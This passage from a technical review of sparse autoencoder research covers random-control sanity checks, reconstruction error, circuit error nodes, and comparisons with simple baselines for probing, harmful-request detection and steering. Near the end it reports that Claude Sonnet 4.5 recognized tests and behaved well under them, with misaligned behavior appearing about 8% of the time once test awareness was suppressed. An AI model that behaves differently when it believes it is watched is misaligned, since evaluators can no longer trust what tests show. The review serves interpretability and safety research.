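Korznikov's team kept the trained language model and randomized the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens, and compared each with three controls:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the decoder directions are random and never change. Training can still adjust the encoder, so latents can learn when to fire but not what to write.
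- In the Frozen Encoder, the directions that determine when latents fire are random and never change. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the decoder directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. The encoder can change freely.

In the headline comparison, the controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, as measured by RAVEL. These figures combine the results of different controls. The full results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160 are less even:

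| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing came from the Frozen Decoder, which did poorly at editing. The 0.73 for editing came from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which was also the control that came close on interpretability. The Frozen Encoder was much harder to interpret, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

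The probing result is the most damaging for the metric. The gap is only 0.03, and Chanin found that two runs of this test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. This is partly because probing depends only on when latents fire, which the Frozen Decoder's encoder learns normally. But the Frozen Encoder still reached 0.64 without learning which inputs its latents respond to. Korznikov's team attributes this to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of random directions, a few will separate any two kinds of text reasonably well, and the test picks the best one. The trained SAE has a larger lead when the probe uses five latents, which suggests that this version is a somewhat better test.

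Editing scores should be measured from 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing always leaves the other facts intact but never changes the intended one. One control on Llama 3 8B had an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485. The trained SAEs at that layer scored only 0.53, so the test could barely distinguish them from the control. The same was true at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. At layer 12, where the test does work, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above the 0.5 baseline, the Frozen Encoder 0.14 and the Frozen Decoder 0.05.

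The fully frozen controls did not fully match the trained SAEs. Across two designs, three layers and five kinds of control, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the tests could easily have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons.

The team tried two ways of drawing the frozen directions and reported the better one for each control. For the Frozen Decoder, the better way was to match the covariance of the real activations, so the directions were random but pointed more often where activations vary most. This gave an explained variance of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for directions spread evenly over the whole space.

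### Why a decoder that can move is a weaker control

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the only control that matched the trained SAE at editing, and it is the least random of the three. If r is a latent's starting direction, training can turn it into

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. The length is still 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, a feature's direction is almost perpendicular to a random r, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore set u very close to the feature, which raises the similarity from 0.02 to about 0.6. The encoder has no such limit and can learn to fire exactly when the feature is present. The latent then writes the feature along with a fixed random component. If several latents share the same feature, their random components partly average out.

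Korznikov's team argues that this control can't learn real features. They calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 latents can reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is right, but it counts only latents that point exactly along the feature. It excludes a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to the feature, even though such a latent carries a great deal of learned information.

The team also tightened the limit. The column for the learned part shows how much of a direction can be set by training, which is 0.6 in the formula above.

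| Required similarity to start | Learned part | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Editing performance barely fell as the limit rose from 0.80 to 0.95, which supports the team's claim that these scores are insensitive to how far the directions can move. But removing the last 0.31 of learned movement reduced explained variance and editing performance more than all the earlier tightening had. This small learned part evidently contributes much of the performance, so the Soft-Frozen Decoder is better evidence that SAEs tolerate imprecise directions than that they learn nothing.

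The team chose this control because a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training steps, when most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started. By the end of training, it explained 86%. The team calls this lazy training, meaning that the SAE reconstructs well by making small adjustments to random directions.

Other work supports the observation but suggests that stopping training early partly explains it. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, when compute is limited, reconstruction can look finished while decoders from different seeds are barely more alike than random dictionaries. With enough training, however, the similarity Liu measured on one layer of Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times that of random dictionaries. Korznikov's SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, while those in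 Gemma Scope were trained on 4 to 16 billion. Longer training might widen the gap to the controls, but the study did not test this.

### Whether the metrics or the SAEs are at fault

Several researchers blamed the metric for the results of the random transformer study. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, so a random network full of them will score well. The same commenter had found a latent in a trained model that tracks position in the text, and expected no such latent in a random one. In a post, Garriga-Alonso likewise takes the result as a sign that automated interpretability is still poor, and expects it to improve as language models write more specific descriptions.

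To distinguish a trained network from a random one, the test would have to measure something in the latents that a random network can't provide, as the board-game scores do and the entropy measure partly does. Better descriptions alone would not be enough, because a perfectly accurate description of a latent for "papers" would raise the random network's score too.

Another commenter's explanation was that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. SAEs trained on random transformers show that this can happen, because their latents reflect the text and nothing the transformer learned in training. This would be a problem even if every metric were sound, since a latent could accurately track a concept in the text that the trained model never uses. Causal tests are the natural way to rule this out, but RAVEL had enough range to do so at only one of the three layers that Korznikov's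 team examined.

Even if the metrics are at fault, the SAEs remain unproven. If a test can't separate trained SAEs from random controls, past successes on it are weak evidence that the SAEs work. The artificial datasets also reveal failures that don't depend on automated descriptions, because the learned features can be compared directly with the true ones.

Korznikov's team presents its controls as a routine check, "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". The team recommends that anyone proposing a new design train all three controls on the same data with the same settings, test them on every metric used to support the design, repeat the comparison with several seeds, and report the gap for each metric separately. The gap between the new design and the fully frozen controls deserves the most weight, since the Soft-Frozen Decoder can learn much of what a normal SAE learns.

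## The part of the activation that dictionaries fail to explain

Even an SAE that clearly beats random controls leaves part of each activation unexplained, called the error vector e = x − x̂. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso estimates that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance. Variance measures squared length, so the typical length of the error is √0.2, or about 45%, of the length of the centred activation (the activation minus its mean). Halving the error's length would require an SAE that explains 95% of the variance.

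### Whether the errors do unusual damage

A language model is more sensitive to changes in some activation directions than in others, so two reconstruction errors of the same size can affect its predictions differently. *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals, then measuring the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

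Rescaling the original activation to the length of its reconstruction had almost no effect on the predictions, so shrinkage did not cause the gap. Errors accumulating over a text did not fully explain it either, because the gap remained above a factor of two when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random point, but others did far more.

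Gurnee suspected that random points might be an unfair comparison. If activations vary in only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model mostly ignores the rest, half of a random perturbation's squared length lies in dimensions that hardly matter. A commenter suggested an explanation more favorable to SAEs, in which the model filters out faint noise spread over many features, so an error concentrated on a few real features would do more damage. Gurnee replied that almost every reconstruction should then be worse than a random point, which was not the case.

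*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) made the comparison fairer by taking the difference between two unrelated activations, scaling it to the length of the SAE error, and adding it to the original activation. This moves the activation in a direction in which activations actually vary. The effect was generally close to that of the SAE error, but how close depended on the layer. *Interim research report* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) had instead moved the original activation towards another one, which does extra damage because it subtracts part of the original. The report now includes a note expressing less confidence in its results.

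SAE errors therefore do about as much damage as a realistic change of the same length to the activation, which suggests that they contain information the model uses.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what the error consists of in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs and about 247,000 activations:

1. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map B that predicts the error from the original activation, so that e ≈ Bx.
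2. They called the prediction Bx the linear error and the remainder, e − Bx, the nonlinear error.
3. They measured how both parts changed with the SAE's width and L0.

Linear error should come largely from features for which the SAE has no latents, and nonlinear error largely from inaccuracies in the latents it does have. Suppose an SAE has no latent for some feature, and the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the directions the SAE has learned. The SAE then misses the projection of x onto that direction, which a linear map can compute exactly. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1, however, leaves an error of 0.9 when its feature has a strength of 0.9 and no error when the strength is 1.1, and no linear map can reproduce that jump.

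The linear maps explained between 15% and 72% of the error vector on new activations, and less for SAEs that were wider or had a higher L0. Engels and colleagues summarize this as about half, but Shi and colleagues caution that the scores are averages over coordinates and need not equal the share of the total error explained. Predicting only the error's squared length worked better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Wide SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as narrow ones.

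In the two middle layers they studied most closely, linear error shrank as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. In other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat. For SAEs with n latents and an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 n^−0.317.

This gives 31% for 16K latents and 22% for 1M. Extrapolated to unlimited width, the fit still leaves 18.6% unexplained. That is more than the nonlinear error alone, so the fit implies that some linear error would remain at any width.

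Engels and colleagues explain the pattern with a three-part model:

e = missing features + dense signal + mistakes on learned features.

The dense signal is anything in the activation that is not a sum of a few feature directions. Only the error from missing features shrinks as the SAE gets wider. To test whether their method could separate these parts, the team treated SAE reconstructions as activations and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense signal correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the input, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output. But the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, so its accuracy on real activations depends on how closely they resemble SAE reconstructions.

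Other differences between the two parts were modest. A new SAE left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the nonlinear error and 54% when trained on the linear error. The latents of the SAE trained on nonlinear error also scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size. The term "nonlinear error" describes how the error relates to the activation, so it does not imply that the model has nonlinear features.

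### What the error might contain

The simplest candidate explanation is that the SAE has not yet learned some rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) work out what this predicts in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. If every feature is a single direction, an SAE with N latents does best by learning the N most common features. If the frequency of the feature with rank i is also proportional to i^−(1+α), the loss from missing features falls towards zero as N^−α. This fits the shrinking linear error but not the apparent floor.

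A second possibility is that some features need more than one direction. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work that found days of the week and months arranged in circles inside GPT-2 small. A circle takes up two dimensions, but an SAE can cover it with many latents, each covering a short arc. Michaud's team trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents.

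Such shapes, called feature manifolds, could use up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. Suppose the loss on a manifold falls as n^−β when n latents represent it, with β smaller than α. Total loss then falls only as N^−β, and the number of features found grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation with a single common manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

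If features lie on manifolds, then, error should fall slowly as the dictionary grows, and many latents should be nearly identical. Manifolds alone would not impose a floor on the error, because ever finer arcs can approximate a circle as closely as desired. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs waste latents in this way. In their toy experiments, the problem disappeared when points also varied in their distance from the center. A feature that no linear subspace contains could create a floor, but the example Engels and colleagues cite comes from small recurrent networks trained on synthetic tasks, which is weak evidence about large language models.

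Dense signals should leave a floor on the reconstruction error that a higher L0 can lower but extra width can't remove. Gurnee notes that GPT-2 small's position embeddings span about 20 dimensions, so an SAE needs about 20 active latents on every token to represent position accurately. A sparsity penalty discourages using that many latents. With λ = 0.4, for example, an L1 penalty subtracts 0.2 from each strength, so a signal of length 1 along a single direction keeps a strength of 0.8. If the same signal is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, each strength starts at 0.1 and the penalty reduces them all to zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that in an idealized L1 decoder, the penalty suppresses high-dimensional variation more than a simple cue that accompanies it, even when the dictionary is perfect.

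There is good evidence that dense signals exist. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by the same number of sparse latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. Some dense latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how confident the model is in its next token. Dense latents often come in pairs with opposite directions, which together represent a single line.

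This experiment concerns signals that SAEs capture, so it doesn't show how much of the error is dense. But it raises the concern that penalties on frequent latents, such as the one in Gemma Scope 2, might push real signals into the error. Gao's team at OpenAI had also suspected an unstructured component. In their control with random Gaussian data, the fitted exponent for width was −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 activations. At those rates, ten times as many latents would cut the error by about 9% on the random data and 45% on the activations.

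The encoder may also contribute to the unexplained part. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard encoder cannot recover every sparse combination when there are more features than dimensions, even if slower methods can. The encoder computes its pre-activations with one linear map, so they cannot vary in more dimensions than the activation has, and applying a simple function to each entry cannot make up for this. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortization gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) still treats this gap as a basic limitation of standard SAEs.

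If the encoder were the main source of error, the error would persist in wider SAEs but fall when a better procedure chose the latents' strengths for the same dictionary. Engels and colleagues tried this with gradient pursuit, which builds up a set of active latents step by step. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. This is evidence that the encoder was not a large source of error in those SAEs, but the test is incomplete because their decoders had trained alongside the weaker encoder. O'Neill's team trained with a more expressive encoder and found that it made latents for GPT-2 more interpretable.

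The explanations are compatible, and the measurements suggest that the error has a mixture of causes. Missing features are a good explanation for the error that wider SAEs remove. It is uncertain how much of the remaining error is dense signal and how much is the SAE's own mistakes, because the method for separating them assumes that no linear map can predict the mistakes.

### Error nodes in circuits

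Researchers who trace a model's computation through SAE latents can't simply discard the error. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) write each activation as x = x̂ + e and include e in the graph of the computation as a separate error node. They then estimate how much each latent and error node affects a particular behavior, and keep those with the largest effects as the circuit.

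One of the tasks Marks and colleagues studied is choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" rather than "do". They measured a circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value. With SAEs, about 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma 2 2B. Explaining half of the performance with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. These counts favor the SAEs because an error node in Gemma 2 2B is a vector of 2,304 numbers, while a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and they also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely reduced performance.

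The workaround is needed because the latents do not explain the whole computation. Because x̂ + e always equals x, the full graph matches the model no matter how bad the SAE is. It would match even if the SAE always returned zero, since the error nodes would then carry all the information. Researchers can learn more by measuring how much of a behavior depends on those nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still adds error terms to SAEs at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and Anthropic's attribution graphs also contain error nodes.

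*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* (2025), from a project at AI Safety Camp, examines what these nodes do in the verb task. It reports that replacing the last token's residual-stream errors with their averages in all but the last two layers reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 important latents in layers 18 and 19 raised it to 0.75–0.85. Much of the error in earlier layers therefore seems to matter because it helps the model compute features that later SAEs capture.

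The project's preferred explanation was that the model builds some features over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer misses the intermediate steps. Earlier SAEs might also lack the relevant features. A commenter suggested that removing the errors could produce unfamiliar activations that later layers handle badly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the errors evidently contained information about the subject. Replacing the errors from a prompt with a singular subject with those from a prompt with a plural subject, or the reverse, pushed the model towards the other verb form.

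### A puzzle or evidence against the method

Most researchers treated the error as a puzzle, but some asked early on whether they should stop using SAEs. Anders and Bloom (2024) raised this question in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, where they also considered poor training, dense signals and mistaken assumptions as explanations for the error. Gurnee proposed closing the gap with better training methods. Engels and colleagues concluded that there was room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger."

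*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) introduced end-to-end SAEs, which train directly on the change in the model's next-token probabilities. These SAEs preserve predictions better at a given L0, but Lee and Heimersheim found that moving activations along their latents' directions did not affect GPT-2 more than moving them along the directions of ordinary SAE latents. Researchers have also continued to work on the encoder. For example, Yin and colleagues proposed a learned activation function.

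Garriga-Alonso lists poor reconstruction among the reasons for researchers' growing discontent but still considers SAEs promising. That is defensible because a large error doesn't mean that the latents an SAE has found are wrong. There is stronger evidence against the hope that wider dictionaries alone would eventually explain everything. In both OpenAI's and Engels's fits, the predicted error at a fixed L0 levels off well above zero as dictionaries widen, and a much higher L0 would give up the short list of active latents that made SAEs attractive.

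## Comparisons with simple baselines on practical tasks

An SAE that misses part of every activation could still be the best tool for practical tasks such as detecting a concept in a text or changing what a model writes. Three groups tested this in early 2025, and simple alternatives usually did better than SAEs. The studies are not entirely independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worked on two of them.

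### Probing with few or unreliable labels

An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B learns a weight for each of 3,584 dimensions, so it can easily overfit when there are only a few dozen labeled examples or some labels are wrong. A probe on a few SAE latents has far fewer weights to learn, so it should perform better in these conditions if the latents represent real concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player.

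They built SAE probes much as SAEBench does for sparse probing, but used 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents and only the layer 20 activation of each text's last token. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. They scored all probes by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

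Kantamneni et al. tested whether practitioners benefit from having SAE probes as an extra option. For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. An SAE probe chosen because of a lucky validation score can therefore lower the test AUC.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the rule picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain with training sets as small as two examples, or when the share of positive examples varied from 5% to 95%.

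Validation scores are a poor guide if labels are wrong or the test texts differ from the training texts, so for these conditions the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average, both when they flipped up to half of the training labels and on eight tasks with altered test texts.

One of the altered tasks trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English text and tested them on French text. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, because it did not fire on the French translation. It had learned something closer to an English phrase than to the concept suggested by its automated description, "mentions of living rooms".

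An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology-related dataset. It took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, not only on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But their rivals still saw only the last token. The team therefore added a probe that learns which tokens matter. If xₜ is the activation at token t, and q and v are learned vectors, its score is

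Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v),

where the weights aₜ are the softmax of xₜ·q over all tokens, so they are positive and sum to 1. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that another positive result, on Gemma models, also relied on last-token baselines, although the studies differ in too many other ways to blame the baselines alone.

Better SAE designs have hardly changed how SAEs compare with simple baselines. Kantamneni's team tested eight designs, from the original ReLU to Matryoshka, and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The new design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat standard SAEs on SAEBench's probing tasks but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

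The choice of layer did favor the baselines. The team used layer 20 because the baselines performed best there. Some concepts may correspond to a few clean latents only at another layer, and a dense probe can make up for a badly chosen layer more easily because it combines many weak signals.

### Recognizing harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind studied a single task in more depth, training a probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognize harmful requests even when the user disguises them in ways not seen in training. Their 4,046 training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks, such as role-play instructions, to some harmful prompts and made others innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks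 and different innocuous tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

The team expected probes on a few latents to transfer better to these new prompts, because they would have less capacity to learn misleading cues. The opposite happened:

- A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training and above 0.999 on the new prompts.
- A single latent could not even fit the training set.
- About 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the new ones.
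- Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

The team's detailed account of its results is milder than this summary. With five or more latents, SAE probes "largely" closed the gap, and the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE sometimes came close to the dense probe. The dense probe was nearly perfect, so SAEs could at best have matched it.

Dense probes trained on the SAE's full reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, so using only a few latents was not the whole problem. Their AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on the new ones. On the new prompts, the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from less than 1 in 1,000 with the original activations to about 1 in 20 with the reconstructions. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap only to 0.039, so the SAEs were discarding information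 that mattered for generalization.

Smith's team could not explain why the SAE probes transferred badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed or distorted the relevant ones. Misleading cues may also have their own latents, in which case a probe restricted to a few latents could still rely on those cues. This possibility undermines the team's original reason for expecting an advantage.

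### Steering towards a chosen concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model's writing towards them. It sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts were automatically generated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, so each concept already had a latent assigned to it. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that contained each concept, and the Gemma models supplied 72 that did not. The detection test included hard cases, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

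For steering, the team tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept. They chose the best strength using five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. Scores are on the 0-to-2 scale described earlier, which combines ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
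| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small matrices added to it. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction jointly for detection and steering.

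The detection results reflect the quality of the descriptions more than that of the latents. Using the training texts to choose a better latent raised AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to difference in means. The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

The same change did not improve steering. A latent that detects a concept well may have little effect when a researcher adds its direction to the model's activations. The linear probe was likewise excellent at detection but worse at steering than either SAE method. The claim in the paper's subtitle that simple baselines outperform SAEs holds for prompting, fine-tuning and difference in means, but not for linear probes or PCA. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAE scores partly reflected poor descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more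 abstract concepts.

### What the 2026 reply changed

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out to show that better labels would fix SAEs' poor results. They took concepts from the tags that users attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. They looked for SAE latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B that fire on a large share of tokens in posts with a given tag and rarely elsewhere.

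They measured the match with a calibrated F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The factor c adjusts for how common the tag is. If π is the tag's actual share of posts and π₀ a chosen reference share, then

c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π)).

The reference share was 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, c is about 10, so a false positive counts about ten times as much as a missed post. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag, and a latent picks out 60 of them and five posts without it. Its ordinary F1 is 0.73, but its calibrated score is 0.57.

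The procedure dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with too little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. For steering, it fixed the latent's activation at one value for every token and left the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Jørgensen and Hansen chose this value separately for each latent from 20 settings. They say AxBench instead used one strength for all latents, but AxBench reports choosing the strength separately for each concept.

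On several forums, steering scores matched those AxBench had reported for LoRA on this model, which were 0.60 and 0.58 at the two layers tested. AxBench's SAE scores were 0.19 and 0.14. Prompting still did better overall, though steering nearly matched it on the rating for the concept alone. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with random latents and their Neuronpedia descriptions, scores were about as low as AxBench's SAE scores. Latents selected by the new procedure did better even with their Neuronpedia descriptions, so part of the gain came from choosing different latents.

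The reply is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen latents can do, but it doesn't show that SAEs outperform simple baselines on the same task. Wu's team had each method steer towards every concept in a sample, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they found a good latent. The LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, probably because the tags are simpler. A fair test would run LoRA and difference in means on the tags too.

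Another steering benchmark, CLaS-Bench, which Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed, gives some idea of what such a test might find. Researchers used labeled examples to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. Both versions used labels, so supervision alone does not explain the gap. But the scores come from different layers, so the SAE may not be the only cause.

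### DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would deprioritize fundamental SAE research. They called their results on harmful requests disheartening but said these alone did not justify the change. Kantamneni's and Wu's results also supported it, as did a study of unlearning by Eoin Farrell and others. Farrell's group tried to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons by fixing related latents at set values, which worked less well than existing unlearning methods. SAEs also had known defects, such as absorption and missing features.

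The few clear wins seemed narrow to Smith and colleagues. In one, switching off latents stopped a model from writing regular expressions, a simple concept that an SAE should find easily. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat baselines. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on whether researchers had tried the right tasks. The team admitted that this was hard to judge, because a single failure might only mean that the task was unsuitable.

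In the announcement, the team still expected SAEs to help in some situations, especially in exploring puzzling model behavior, and it later released Gemma Scope 2. It did not say that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. It also did not claim that the flaws were permanent, since fundamental problems are hard to tell apart from fixable ones. It recommended spending less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on understanding why SAEs fail at useful tasks. The team itself planned to study how training changes a model, as well as models that researchers train to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

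In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made this a general policy. It recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety, finding a measurable task on current models that tracks that goal, and trying the simplest methods first. The team also criticized its own SAE research for spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity without knowing how a lower but still substantial error affected what SAEs could do.

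Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests, partly because it often recognized that it was being tested. Researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, misaligned behavior appeared about 8% of the time. SAEs did not beat this simple method, although researchers had hoped they would provide cleaner directions.

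In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that the team had found SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses that nobody expected, but worse than linear probes and steering vectors when a researcher already knows which concept to look for.

### Whether a supervised probe is an unfair rival

Defenders of SAEs object that linear probes are trained on labels for the exact concept being tested, while SAEs are trained without labels. This objection applies only to one row of the AxBench table, where the SAE latent was chosen by its description. In both probing studies, the SAE probes used the same labels as the baselines to choose latents and set weights. In AxBench, using labels removed most of the SAE's disadvantage in detection but none of it in steering.

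A related argument, made by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, is that SAEs were bound to lose at probing because the reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This argument works when training data is plentiful, but not when it is scarce. With a handful of examples, one latent that matches the concept could easily beat a dense probe that has to estimate thousands of weights. Kantamneni's team included tests with so few examples for this reason, and the SAE probes still brought no average gain.

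SAEs might also learn the model's own concepts, which could differ from those of the people who wrote the labels. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement suggested that the SAE might have found a concept that the model uses and that is close to harmful intent. If so, a fairer test would be to predict the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. But this mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because linear probes still detected features better than any SAE did in SynthSAEBench, where the labels are the true features. A latent for a slightly different concept is also of little use to someone who needs to catch harmful requests.

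Sam Marks, who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made the stronger objection that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalize better. In his view, the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and a negative result counts against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. Smith's team had also become unsure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

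*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* supports Marks on this point. Its frozen random controls trailed trained SAEs by only 3% to 8% when probes used five latents, so a win for SAEs would not have proved much either.

A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that it would have been acceptable for SAEs to finish slightly behind the best method, but that the large gap suggested they had failed to find the right concepts. This reply is convincing for single latents but less so for groups of five or more, where the team's own detailed results show only a small remaining gap.

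### Finding concepts nobody has labeled

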